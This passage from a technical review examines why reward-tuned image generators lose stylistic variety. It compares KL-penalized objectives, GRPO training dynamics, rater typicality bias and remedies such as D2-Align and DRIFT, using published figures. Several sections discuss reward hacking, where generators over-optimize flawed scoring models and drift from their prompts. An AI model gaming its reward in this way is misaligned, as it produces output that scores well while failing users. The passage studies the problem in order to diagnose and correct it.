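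The group comparison in methods such as Flow-GRPO makes the nominal beta hard to interpret. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying beta by that standard deviation. With rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the standard deviation for the generator's output as a whole cannot exceed 0.05, so a nominal beta of 0.05 acts roughly like 0.0025 or less. By the table's calculation, practically all the pictures would then be glossy.

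### Narrow targets and narrow models

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can be broad or narrow under either direction of the KL penalty, depending mainly on beta, the reward gaps and the reference probabilities. Many researchers have instead blamed the loss of variety on the penalty's direction. The usual penalty, which averages over the tuned model's outputs, is commonly thought to settle on one kind of output, and forward KL, which averages over the reference model's outputs, to cover them all.

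The experiments testing this theory used language models and chemical models that generate molecules, so they don't directly show how image generators behave. In the simplest test, a small language model was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. The test was repeated with several values of beta and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training.

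The optimum does not fully explain this result, because with equal rewards it keeps the original proportions of 1s and 2s. A run that ends with only 2s has not reached the optimum, so something during training must have narrowed its output.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that changes the reward. It picks the most probable output above a quality threshold, then resets the rewards of the other acceptable outputs so that all of them are equally probable at the optimum. With a threshold of 0.5, each of the three styles would get a third of the teapots. There would no longer be a default style, even though the raters and the reference model would be unchanged. In the number task, many of the runs with this remedy produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

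The results were less clear on harder tasks. On open-ended questions, the number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after ordinary GRPO and 4.62 with the better version of the remedy. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the drop under GRPO could be due to chance and the gain from the remedy is suggestive at best. In one drug-design task, the remedy produced more distinct high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 at the lower of two thresholds) but did not improve a broader measure of structural variety.

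Dymetman gives another reason why a trained model may be narrower than its target. A real network can represent only some distributions, and the best of these may not closely resemble the target. In his example, three of five possible outputs are valid. One candidate model produces valid outputs 93 per cent of the time and keeps nearly the right mix of them. Another produces valid outputs 98 per cent of the time but gives 88 per cent of its probability to a single output. With his numbers, the narrow candidate scores higher on the objective once beta falls below about 0.064, because the extra 5 points of validity then outweigh its larger KL penalty. An image generator could face a similar trade-off if its network could produce one style without mistakes more easily than five.

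### Training without a penalty

DanceGRPO leaves out the KL penalty by default, so the tilted distribution does not describe its optimum. With reward alone, a generator that repeats one top-scoring picture does as well as one that produces a thousand different pictures with the same score. The outcome therefore depends on how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process in a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. Training adjusts one number per outcome, and the outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. An outcome's advantage here is its reward minus the current average reward. The balance between outcomes A and B then changes at the rate

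rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A · advantage_A − p_B · advantage_B

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, so among outcomes with equal positive advantages, the commonest gains the most.

In the three-style example, the average reward starts at 0.53. The advantages are +0.07 for glossy pictures and −0.03 for the other two styles. Multiplying each advantage by the style's share gives +0.021 for glossy pictures, −0.015 for photos and −0.006 for illustrations. Glossy pictures therefore become more common relative to both other styles. Photos also become less common relative to illustrations, although the two have equal rewards, because photos' larger share makes their downward update larger. With a KL penalty, the optimum would keep the original ratio of photos to illustrations, so a change in that ratio gives some evidence about which mechanism was at work.

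When two styles tie for the highest score, the more common one can extend its lead. Suppose photos and glossy pictures both scored 0.6, illustrations scored 0.5, and photos were already more common than glossy pictures. Photos would then increase their lead over glossy pictures for as long as any illustrations remained. This could explain why the language model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained usually settled on the number it was already more likely to produce.

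However, Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that collapse does not depend on unequal rewards. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and their equation predicts no change. They also describe the collapse as independent of KL regularization, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum is the tilted distribution.

The equation also allows the leading style to change during training. For example, a common style might make up 60 per cent of the output and earn a reward of 0.55, while a rare one makes up 1 per cent and earns 0.6, and all other styles earn 0.5. At first the common style extends its lead over the rare one, because its update is about 16 times as large. The rare style can overtake it only much later, if training lasts that long. If training stopped early, the common style would be the default because of its large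 initial share and above-average reward, even though the rare style scores higher.

Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with several equally good destinations. On the two-dimensional grid, ordinary GRPO mostly reached only one of them, even with an added incentive to explore. Their correction divides each reward by the estimated probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have. The model then ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards, which in the teapot example would be 37.5 per cent glossy and 31.25 per cent for each of the others. The correction cut the error by about nine-tenths on the two-dimensional grid, but by less than a third on the four-dimensional one. Their other experiments used language models and chemical models. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a related argument and proposes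 a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

### When raters favour the familiar

So far, the favoured style has been the one with the higher reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a mechanism that can narrow the output even when no style is better than another. They propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar examples over unusual ones of equal quality. In their model, the reward is

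r(y) = r_true(y) + alpha · log p_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the output's real quality and alpha is the strength of the bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. The reference model's probability stands in for familiarity, on the grounds that a model trained on a great deal of text assigns high probability to typical text.

Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

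p_tilt(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y) / beta) · exp((alpha / beta) · log p_ref(y))

The last factor equals p_ref(y) raised to the power alpha / beta, so the expression simplifies to

p_tilt(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) · exp(r_true(y) / beta)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". With any positive alpha, the exponent on the reference probability is above 1, which makes common outputs more common and rare outputs rarer. If the three teapot styles are equally good and alpha equals beta, the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 66 per cent photos, 24 per cent glossy pictures and 11 per cent illustrations. If alpha is four times beta, photos make up about 92 per cent.

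This time photos outnumber glossy pictures. A reward gap favours the style that the scoring model rates highest, while typicality bias favours the style that the reference model already produced most. These two effects can oppose each other. If glossy pictures really are better by 0.1 and raters have a typicality bias, glossy pictures outnumber photos only when alpha and beta add up to less than about 0.196. If alpha alone is larger than that, photos lead at every value of beta, even though the glossy pictures are better.

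*Verbalized Sampling* estimates alpha using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated text responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more probable response was also rated more helpful. They estimated alpha at 0.57 with probabilities from one base language model and 0.65 with those from another, both ± 0.07.

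These estimates are evidence of a bias in ratings of text, but they do not isolate it completely, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 cannot be used directly in the formula with a chosen beta. A comparable figure for pictures would require ratings of equally good images and a measure of how typical each one is.

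Typicality bias, raters' preference for the familiar, is hard to place among the descriptions of a default style. Its effect is inherited from the raters, but the result looks like mode collapse, and the winning style depends on the reference model. If that model already makes more glossy pictures than any other kind, a preference for gloss and a preference for the familiar both favor glossy pictures, so a glossy default is not evidence for one over the other.

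A model may still be capable of variety after training narrows its output. Zhang and colleagues found that language models gave more varied answers when asked for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as under direct prompting. Training had made certain answers dominant for ordinary requests without removing the others.

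### Working backwards to a reward

The tilted distribution goes from a reward to a tuned model. Taking logarithms and rearranging reverses the calculation:

r(y) = beta · log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + constant

This is the implicit reward, the reward function that would make a tuned model optimal relative to its reference model. The constant, beta · log Z, is the same for every picture produced from the prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

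At a beta of 0.05, the glossy share in the example rose from 0.30 to 0.76, and 0.05 · log(0.76 / 0.30) is about 0.046. Photos fell from 0.50 to 0.171 and illustrations from 0.20 to 0.069, and the same formula gives about −0.054 for both. Adding 0.554 to each of the three values recovers the original rewards of 0.6 for glossy images and 0.5 for photos and illustrations.

Someone who saw only the pictures would not know beta. If they assumed a beta of 0.5, the gap between glossy pictures and the others would be 1.0, and if they assumed 0.01, it would be 0.02. In a Bradley–Terry model, the first gap would mean a clear preference for gloss and the second near indifference. The pictures show the order of the styles and the relative sizes of the gaps, but not how strong the supposed preference is.

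The formula also applies to models that no one trained on a reward. Suppose a software fault during training makes a generator produce 90 per cent illustrations, 5 per cent photos and 5 per cent glossy pictures. At an assumed beta of 0.05, its implicit reward is about 0.19 higher for illustrations than for photos, and about 0.03 higher for glossy pictures than for photos, although nothing in the process evaluated these styles. Glossy pictures rank above photos only because the fault reduced their share by a smaller factor. Any tuned model has an implicit reward in this sense, as long as it can produce every picture that the reference model can and no others.

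Changing a sampling setting can also have the same effect as a reward. In the earlier example of dog pictures, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 5 changed the odds of a close-up from 3:1 to 243:1. With beta at 0.05, this shift is equivalent to a reward of about 0.22 for close-ups, although the network's weights had not changed.

The method can also miss a default style. The implicit reward measures only how tuning changed the reference model, so it does not reflect a style that came from the original training images or from an aesthetic filter. If the reference model makes glossy pictures 95 per cent of the time and tuning changes nothing, the implicit reward is the same for every picture.

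Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a special case because its implicit reward is, by design, an estimate of raters' preferences. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain that DPO fits a model within this class of implicit rewards. It fits the difference between two outputs' implicit rewards to people's choices between them, using a beta that the developers set in advance. The estimate can still be wrong, particularly for outputs unlike those in the training pairs.

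### Inferring a preference from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about inferring preferences from behaviour, with humans in mind. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, rationally or not. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward.

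A generator that makes 76 per cent of its teapots glossy could have a reward for gloss and a planner that usually chooses the style with the higher reward. It could also have a reward against gloss and a planner that usually chooses the style with the lower reward. Or the reward may be zero for every style, and the planner may just be a rule for producing styles in those proportions. Generating more teapots would not help to choose between these explanations, because all three predict the same output.

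Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong answers. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so a generator that hates gloss and acts against its preferences is about as simple as one that likes gloss and acts on them. The explanation with no reward is among the simplest, since it has little to describe beyond the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and limit their claim to reasonable languages. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the agent's values or rationality that cannot be derived from its behaviour alone.

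The implicit reward depends on the assumption that the generator balances reward against closeness to the reference model exactly as the KL-penalized objective prescribes. If training stopped early or the network could not represent the optimum, the formula still returns a reward, but that reward may differ from the one the developers used.

Researchers who study image generators are in a better position than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. They may know the reward and the training method, and they can examine the network.

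Researchers can also test a fitted reward function. Suppose they recover the rewards of the three teapot styles from a model tuned at a beta of 0.05. If the formula holds, a new model tuned from the same reference at a beta of 0.1 should make about 54 per cent of its teapots glossy. Researchers could also check, across many prompts, whether the fitted rewards match the scores of people who had not seen the generator's output. Success on both tests would be good evidence that tuning had moved the generator towards the raters' taste in the way the theory describes. It would not be evidence that the generator contains a ranking, because the training objective predicts the same results either way.

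*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made language models' writing more predictable but barely increased their taste for predictable writing when they judged texts. An implicit reward computed from the change in their writing would have suggested a stronger taste for predictability than their judgments showed. Most image generators don't judge pictures, so this comparison is harder to make for them.

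### Supervised training can restore variety

Fine-tuning need not narrow a generator's range of styles. Supervised training on chosen examples has no reward to maximize, and a perfectly trained model would produce each style as often as it occurs in the examples. If the teapot generator's training set contained 40 per cent photos, 35 per cent glossy pictures and 25 per cent illustrations, perfect training would give those shares, which are more even than the reference model's.

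Skobelev and colleagues measured this effect in language models using collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt match. For the teapot styles, it is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.38 for the reference model, 0.61 after tuning at a beta of 0.05, and 0.345 for the supervised optimum. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it is supposed to imitate, so a ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as those people and a higher ratio means it is less varied.

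Researchers fine-tuned four language models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Beforehand, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 1 matches human variety. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Small training sets could push the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the model that started closest to human variety rose to 2.22 before it came back down.

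In a separate experiment on computer programs, two of the four models began with more variety than the human solutions and two with less. Supervised training on human examples moved all four towards the human level, reducing variety in the first two and increasing it in the others.

Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data would not remove the narrowing built into the KL-penalized objective. Even if a larger set of votes established that raters favour glossy teapots by exactly 52.5 to 47.5, the optimum at a beta of 0.01 would still be almost entirely glossy. A supervised generator would be no more varied if its curators had chosen only glossy pictures.

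## Experiments that change the reward or the training method

In theory, the reward and the training method both shape a tuned generator's default style. Experimenters can try to separate their effects by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If a generator's style changes when developers switch the scoring model that supplies the reward, the style depends on that model, which is evidence against the generator having a taste of its own. If its images become more varied again when developers keep the reward but change the training method, the original method caused some of the loss of variety.

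### One generator, several rewards

Kang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor and, in separate runs, on HPSv2, a scoring model from the same family as HPS-v2.1. Unlike the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 takes the prompt into account. In the aesthetic runs, two methods that send the reward signal straight back into the generator reached high scores, but the pictures became much less varied and matched the prompt much less closely. DDPO, an older trial-and-error method, never reached comparable scores, and its pictures still lost variety quickly.

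Kang and colleagues check for semantic collapse, the loss of agreement with the prompt, with scoring models that compare a picture with its prompt, such as ImageReward. They check for diversity collapse with LPIPS and DreamSim distances. In an experiment with a limited budget of aesthetic scores, they ran a reinforcement learning method called PPO with a KL penalty. Its mean LPIPS distance was 0.47, close to the 0.49 for a version of SQDF, their own method. But its mean ImageReward was −1.35, against 1.14 for SQDF. The PPO pictures had much the same variety of texture and detail, but they matched their prompts far less well. (On DreamSim the gap in variety was wider, 0.44 against 0.53.)

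Variety can also fall while pictures still match their prompts. Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on a combination of HPS-v2.1 and a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt. The CLIP score rose only slightly, from 0.315 to 0.317, but style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.133.

An aesthetic predictor does not measure whether an image matches its prompt. If a generator's pictures of a horse gradually turn into attractive swirls of colour during training, their scores may even rise. Semantic collapse under this reward is therefore weak evidence about taste, because it can happen even if no rater preferred swirls to horses.

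*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator tuned with Flow-GRPO on a reward unrelated to beauty, which was how accurately a text-reading program could read the words requested in the prompt. When asked for a storefront bearing the word "GARDO", the tuned generator produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. Tuning on HPS-v2.1 gives smooth, glossy pictures, and heavy tuning on the aesthetic predictor can give abstract textures. If generators had a native taste for gloss, it should also have appeared when the only reward was for legible text. However, these examples come from different generators and methods, and none of these studies tuned one generator on the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore in turn and asked people to describe the results. A generator could also acquire a new preference from each reward, so the comparison is evidence only against a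 native preference.

He and colleagues use a formal definition of reward hacking, in which a reward is hackable relative to a reference model if a generator that maximizes it can do worse by the true reward than the reference model did. For a default style, the true reward would be what people think of the pictures, which a training program cannot compute. Researchers therefore often look for over-optimization with other automated measures, but a single measure can miss it. When Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 alone, its ImageReward rose from 1.670 to 1.703, so tuning would have looked successful by that measure. But its score on GenEval, an automated check of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

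In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, which introduced a method called DRIFT, Liu and colleagues tuned both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ordinary GRPO (the group comparison without a KL penalty), once on PickScore and once on HPSv2. On the older generator, the mean DreamSim distance fell from 0.75 to 0.38 with PickScore and 0.42 with HPSv2. On the newer one, it fell from 0.65 to 0.38 and 0.39. Variety by this measure fell by 40 to 49 per cent in every run, so the choice between these two scoring models mattered much less than tuning itself.

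This could mean that the method caused most of the narrowing, but PickScore and HPSv2 may also favor similar pictures, since both learned from people's choices between pictures. The prompts behind those choices differ more. HPSv2's developers cleaned many of its prompts to reduce the influence of words that trigger a style, whereas PickScore's users wrote their own prompts, many of them sexually explicit. Liu and colleagues warn that tuning on PickScore may therefore make a generator more likely to produce explicit pictures that nobody asked for, but they report no measurement of this. If it happens, the generator's defaults would reflect what people typed into a website as well as which pictures they chose.

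### Correcting the reward

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced the term preference mode collapse to describe a generator that converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as pictures in a single style or with overexposed lighting. They classify it as a form of reward hacking. "Preference" refers to the human preferences that the scoring model should predict, and the term doesn't imply that the generator has any. The term applies only when the reward causes the convergence, so pictures that became alike for an unrelated reason would not count, even though a user would see the same result.

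Chen and colleagues' first evidence for the cause comes from the oily "minimalist" picture that HPS-v2.1 scored highly and a person marked down. The picture's score fell when they added "realistic" to the prompt before scoring. This is only one example, but it suggested that they could correct the reward by changing the text side of the scoring model.

HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the picture into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the picture by the cosine of the angle between them. A smaller angle gives a higher score. D2-Align, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses a correction vector b to change the prompt's embedding e:

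e_plus = normalize(e + b)

e_minus = normalize(e − b)

corrected target = e_minus + ω · (e_plus − e_minus)

Here "normalize" means rescaling to length 1, and ω is 1.5. The last line has the same form as classifier-free guidance. The same b applies to every prompt.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can reverse a ranking. The prompt's embedding points straight ahead, a glossy picture lies 20 degrees to the right, and a plain one lies 30 degrees to the left. The glossy picture scores 0.94 and the plain one 0.87. If b points left and is a tenth as long as the prompt's embedding, setting ω to 1.5 turns the target about 11 degrees to the left. The glossy picture is then about 31 degrees from the target and scores 0.85, while the plain one is about 19 degrees from it and scores 0.95.

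Chen and colleagues froze the generator, untuned FLUX.1-dev, and ran 3,000 training steps that adjusted b to raise the corrected score of the generator's own pictures. They then fixed b and tuned the generator for 20 steps on the corrected score. Fitting b used no human judgments and moved the target towards what the untuned generator already makes. The correction may therefore work partly as a KL penalty does, by reducing the reward for moving away from the reference model, whether or not it also removes a bias that people dislike.

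To measure the results, the researchers built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four dimensions. The identity prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and genders, with features such as arched eyebrows. The style prompts are used to calculate the style-coverage scores. The layout prompts ask for two to five objects of a given kind, and the tonal prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. Face similarity is the average similarity between pairs of generated faces, so a lower figure means more variety. Layout variety measures how differently objects are placed in pictures made from the same prompt, and tonal variety is the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

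| Method and reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| DanceGRPO, corrected HPS-v2.1 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
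| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align, corrected HPS-v2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

D2-Align has the best figures in the table for faces, style and layout, but it differs from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in more than the reward. It tuned the generator for 20 steps, while they ran for 300, although a step doesn't involve the same amount of training in each method. SRPO also ran for 20 steps and kept most of its variety, so brief training may account for part of the result. But Chen and colleagues report that D2-Align did worse on every measure they charted when they left out the correction.

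The DanceGRPO rows give a cleaner test because Chen and colleagues changed only the reward, keeping the same training procedure and settings. With the corrected reward, all four measures improved. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, which is higher than in the untuned generator. Ordinary HPS-v2.1 had therefore created an incentive for narrower output in DanceGRPO training, and the corrected version largely removed it.

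Bias in the scoring model may not have been the whole problem. Tuning on ordinary HPS-v2.1 raised that score from 0.310 to 0.361, while tuning on the corrected version raised it only to 0.319, less than a fifth of the gain. A generator that has moved less from its reference model will usually have lost less variety, so the corrected model may have kept more variety partly because it moved less. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two DanceGRPO models at the same HPS-v2.1 score, which would have helped test this. However, moving less would not by itself explain why the corrected model had more variety of style, layout and tone than untuned FLUX.1-dev. D2-Align also combined high variety with a larger gain in HPS-v2.1 than the corrected model, reaching 0.343. Chen and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures.

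Adding a CLIP score to the reward had opposite effects on style under two training methods. With Flow-GRPO, it undid about two-thirds of the loss in style, layout and tone, and all of the loss in variety of faces. With DanceGRPO, it improved three measures but lowered style coverage further, from 0.130 to 0.108.

Most DivGenBench prompts name the quality that should vary, so a low score can mean that the generator did not follow the instruction. If a user asks for Baroque, Fauvism and Pointillism and gets three glossy pictures, the pictures fail to match the prompts as well as lacking variety. A CLIP score often helped, which is unsurprising because it rewards agreement with the prompt. This problem affects the measure of layout variety less, because that measure compares pictures made from the same prompt.

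Chen and colleagues also ran a blind comparison on 100 general prompts. Twenty people chose the best of five pictures, one from untuned FLUX.1-dev and one from each of four tuned models. They chose D2-Align's picture 48.2 per cent of the time overall, 61.7 per cent for detail and only 29.0 per cent for colour, where random choice would give 20 per cent. The evidence that people preferred D2-Align is therefore weakest for colour, which the correction should have improved because unnatural colour is part of the glossy look.

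In their other study, on requested variety, people chose D2-Align for style 37.3 per cent of the time, about twice as often as untuned FLUX.1-dev and more than four times as often as the Flow-GRPO model. For tone, they chose D2-Align 33.7 per cent of the time and the untuned generator 26.7 per cent. If tuning on HPS-v2.1 had only passed on a taste that people share, these evaluators should have chosen the Flow-GRPO model more often. That model probably learned some of the scoring model's errors. But the evaluators were judging variety, and they were not the raters whose choices trained HPS-v2.1, so the study can't show how much of the gloss those raters would have disliked.

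### Keeping the reward and changing the method

Liu and colleagues attribute more of the convergence to the training itself. They start from the tilted distribution, which approaches a Dirac delta (a distribution with all its probability at one point) as beta becomes very small. Their paper's title refers to this limit. They then add an argument about how a generator reaches it.

Training estimates each update from pictures the current generator has just made. Once the generator favours one region, most samples come from it, and the KL penalty acts only on sampled pictures. In the teapot example, suppose flat illustrations have fallen to 0.5 per cent of the output. With groups of eight, the size Liu and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 96 per cent of groups contain no illustrations. The penalty can still discourage glossy teapots because there are too many of them. But those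 groups contain no illustrations for the network to learn from, so the probability taken from glossy teapots may go to some other kind of picture. The optimum may still include illustrations, but training has little chance of recovering them.

DRIFT makes three changes to training:

- It generates twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt and trains on a cluster of similar ones, measured by DreamSim.
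- It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, with more noise in the early denoising steps than in the later ones.
- It adds a bonus for pictures that differ from the others in their group, with an upper limit so that the generator can't profit from producing outlandish ones.

Surprisingly, training on similar pictures preserved more variety than training on every picture generated. When both versions generated 16 pictures per prompt, training on the selected eight gave a mean DreamSim distance of 0.58 and a reward of 0.73, while training on all 16 gave 0.47 and 0.54. Liu and colleagues reason that pictures with extreme scores make the generator concentrate too quickly, and they find that scores vary less within clusters of similar pictures. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, so a smaller spread does not in itself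 make the updates smaller. Leaving out outliers can still prevent one picture from dominating the update.

A generator trained with the noise produced more varied pictures even when Liu and colleagues left the prompts unchanged at test time. Adding noise only at test time gave no noticeable improvement.

The bonus for variety changes the reward, so it is hard to count DRIFT as a test of the method alone. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best possible generator unchanged, but the proof would need the bonus to add up to the same amount over every complete denoising run, whatever the picture. By their own calculation, it adds up to a measure of how much the finished picture differs from the rest of its group. If two teapots have the same PickScore, the one that looks less like the rest of its group gets a higher reward, so training with the bonus has a different goal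 from training on PickScore.

Liu and colleagues also tested the changes separately, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore. The selection of similar pictures and the noise, neither of which changes the reward, together raised DreamSim variety by 30 per cent over ordinary GRPO. They also raised the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains, by 13 per cent. The bonus alone raised the same measures by 50 and 22 per cent, and all three changes together raised them by 84 and 31 per cent. Training method therefore affects variety even when the reward is unchanged, but much of DRIFT's advantage depends on rewarding the generator for variety.

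### How much variety comes back

Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT increases variety by 3.88 to 81.42 per cent at matched alignment, meaning at about the same reward as rival methods. The averages in their main results table reproduce both ends of that range, but the rewards in the rows behind those averages aren't matched. DRIFT's reward is higher than its rivals', for example 0.92 against 0.55 to 0.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore. Since variety usually falls as the reward rises, a comparison at equal reward would probably show a larger gain for DRIFT.

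The 81.42 per cent figure is for recall, the share of the untuned generator's range that the tuned one still covers. The untuned generator scores 1 by definition. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, the rival methods scored between 0.07 and 0.14, and DRIFT scored 0.17. DRIFT's relative gain is large, but the generator tuned with it still lost most of the original range.

Recall can also fall without narrowing. If tuning gave every picture a new finish but left the subjects and layouts as varied as before, the new pictures might no longer overlap with the old ones. CADS, a sampling technique that adds noise to the prompt without retraining, produced more variety than untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the DreamSim measure, but its recall was only 0.66.

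The DRIFT experiments are most useful because Liu and colleagues also reran two other remedies, GARDO and DiverseGRPO, on the same generators and rewards. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to suspicious pictures, about 10 per cent of each batch. A picture is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the scoring model used for training than on two others. For example, a picture that beats 90 per cent of its batch on the training score but only 40 and 50 per cent on the others, an average of 45, has a suspicion value of 0.90 − 0.45, or 0.45. GARDO also updates the reference model from time to time and gives extra weight to good pictures that are unlike the rest. It therefore checks the reward as well as changing the training method, but it would miss a preference for gloss that all three scoring models shared.

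He and colleagues tested these ideas on a small artificial problem that used clusters of points instead of pictures. A strong KL penalty kept the reward from rising, and a weak one led to severe mode collapse. With the extra weight for variety, the model covered all the high-reward clusters, including one that the reference model rarely produced.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe generators tuned with GRPO that repeat similar faces and camera angles. Their remedy clusters the pictures, rewards variety across the whole set and applies a stronger KL penalty in the early denoising steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports that the method raises the Vendi score by 13 to 18 per cent with no loss of quality. The DRIFT experiments, run by a team promoting a rival method, support this result reasonably well. In them, DiverseGRPO's Vendi score was 12, 18 and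 19 per cent above that of ordinary GRPO in three settings and 7 per cent below it in the fourth.

The table gives the mean DreamSim distances from Liu and colleagues, rounded to two places.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
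| GARDO | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Measured by DreamSim distances, DRIFT recovers between 23 and 52 per cent of the variety that ordinary GRPO loses. But this measure favours DRIFT, which uses the same distances to choose its training pictures and calculate its bonus. On the Vendi score and on distances between CLIP embeddings, it recovers between 13 and 25 per cent. DiverseGRPO also has a higher Vendi score than DRIFT for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2, at 48.7 against 45.9.

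The KL penalty's small effect in the table is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, because Liu and colleagues set beta to 0.001, and at that strength the optimum itself is likely to be narrow. They also tested Nabla-GFlowNet, a method designed to sample from the tilted distribution, and its DreamSim distances were between 0.40 and 0.46. If it came close to that distribution, even a method that reached the optimum would lose much of the variety. But it may equally have fallen short, since the tests don't measure how close it came.

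Methods can differ more than this under the aesthetic reward, as the earlier comparison of SQDF with a rival showed. Part of SQDF's advantage comes from reducing the credit given to early denoising steps. Without that reduction, the generator eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost significantly more variety and agreement with the prompt. Kang and colleagues attribute this partly to an unreliable training signal for those steps. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Barceló and others that preserves broad variety by tuning only the later steps. This suggests another explanation, that early steps may settle the composition. Training them less would then leave the composition free to vary while the later steps still learned the rewarded finish.

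### Can the effect be divided?

Correcting the reward restored some variety, which points to the scoring model as a cause. Changing the training method while keeping the same reward also restored some, which points to the method. The sizes of the two recoveries can't show how much each cause contributed, because the studies differ too much. Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 and mostly measured whether it could produce variety on request. Liu and colleagues tuned two other generators on PickScore and HPSv2 and mostly measured how much pictures from one prompt differed. For one of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the training prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and the signs of collapse were repeated breeds, poses and backgrounds. A generator could still draw a range of dog breeds after losing the ability to produce Fauvist pictures on request, or the reverse.

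Another difficulty would remain even in better-matched studies, because in the tilted distribution only the reward gap divided by beta affects how far the favoured style takes over. In the teapot example at a beta of 0.05, halving the scoring model's bias would lower the glossy share from 76 to 54 per cent. Doubling beta and leaving the bias alone would do the same. An increase in variety could therefore come from a better reward or a gentler method, and if one remedy works, that does not mean the other would have failed.

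The style a model converges on is more informative. Doubling beta weakens the pull towards gloss but can't turn it into a pull towards matte, whereas changing the reward can. The better evidence for the scoring model's role is therefore that the "minimalist" picture's score fell when the prompt included "realistic", and that a reward for legible text produced noise and blur where HPS-v2.1 produced gloss. The better evidence for the training method's role concerns variety. DRIFT's two changes that didn't alter the reward made pictures more varied, and so did SQDF's treatment of the early steps.

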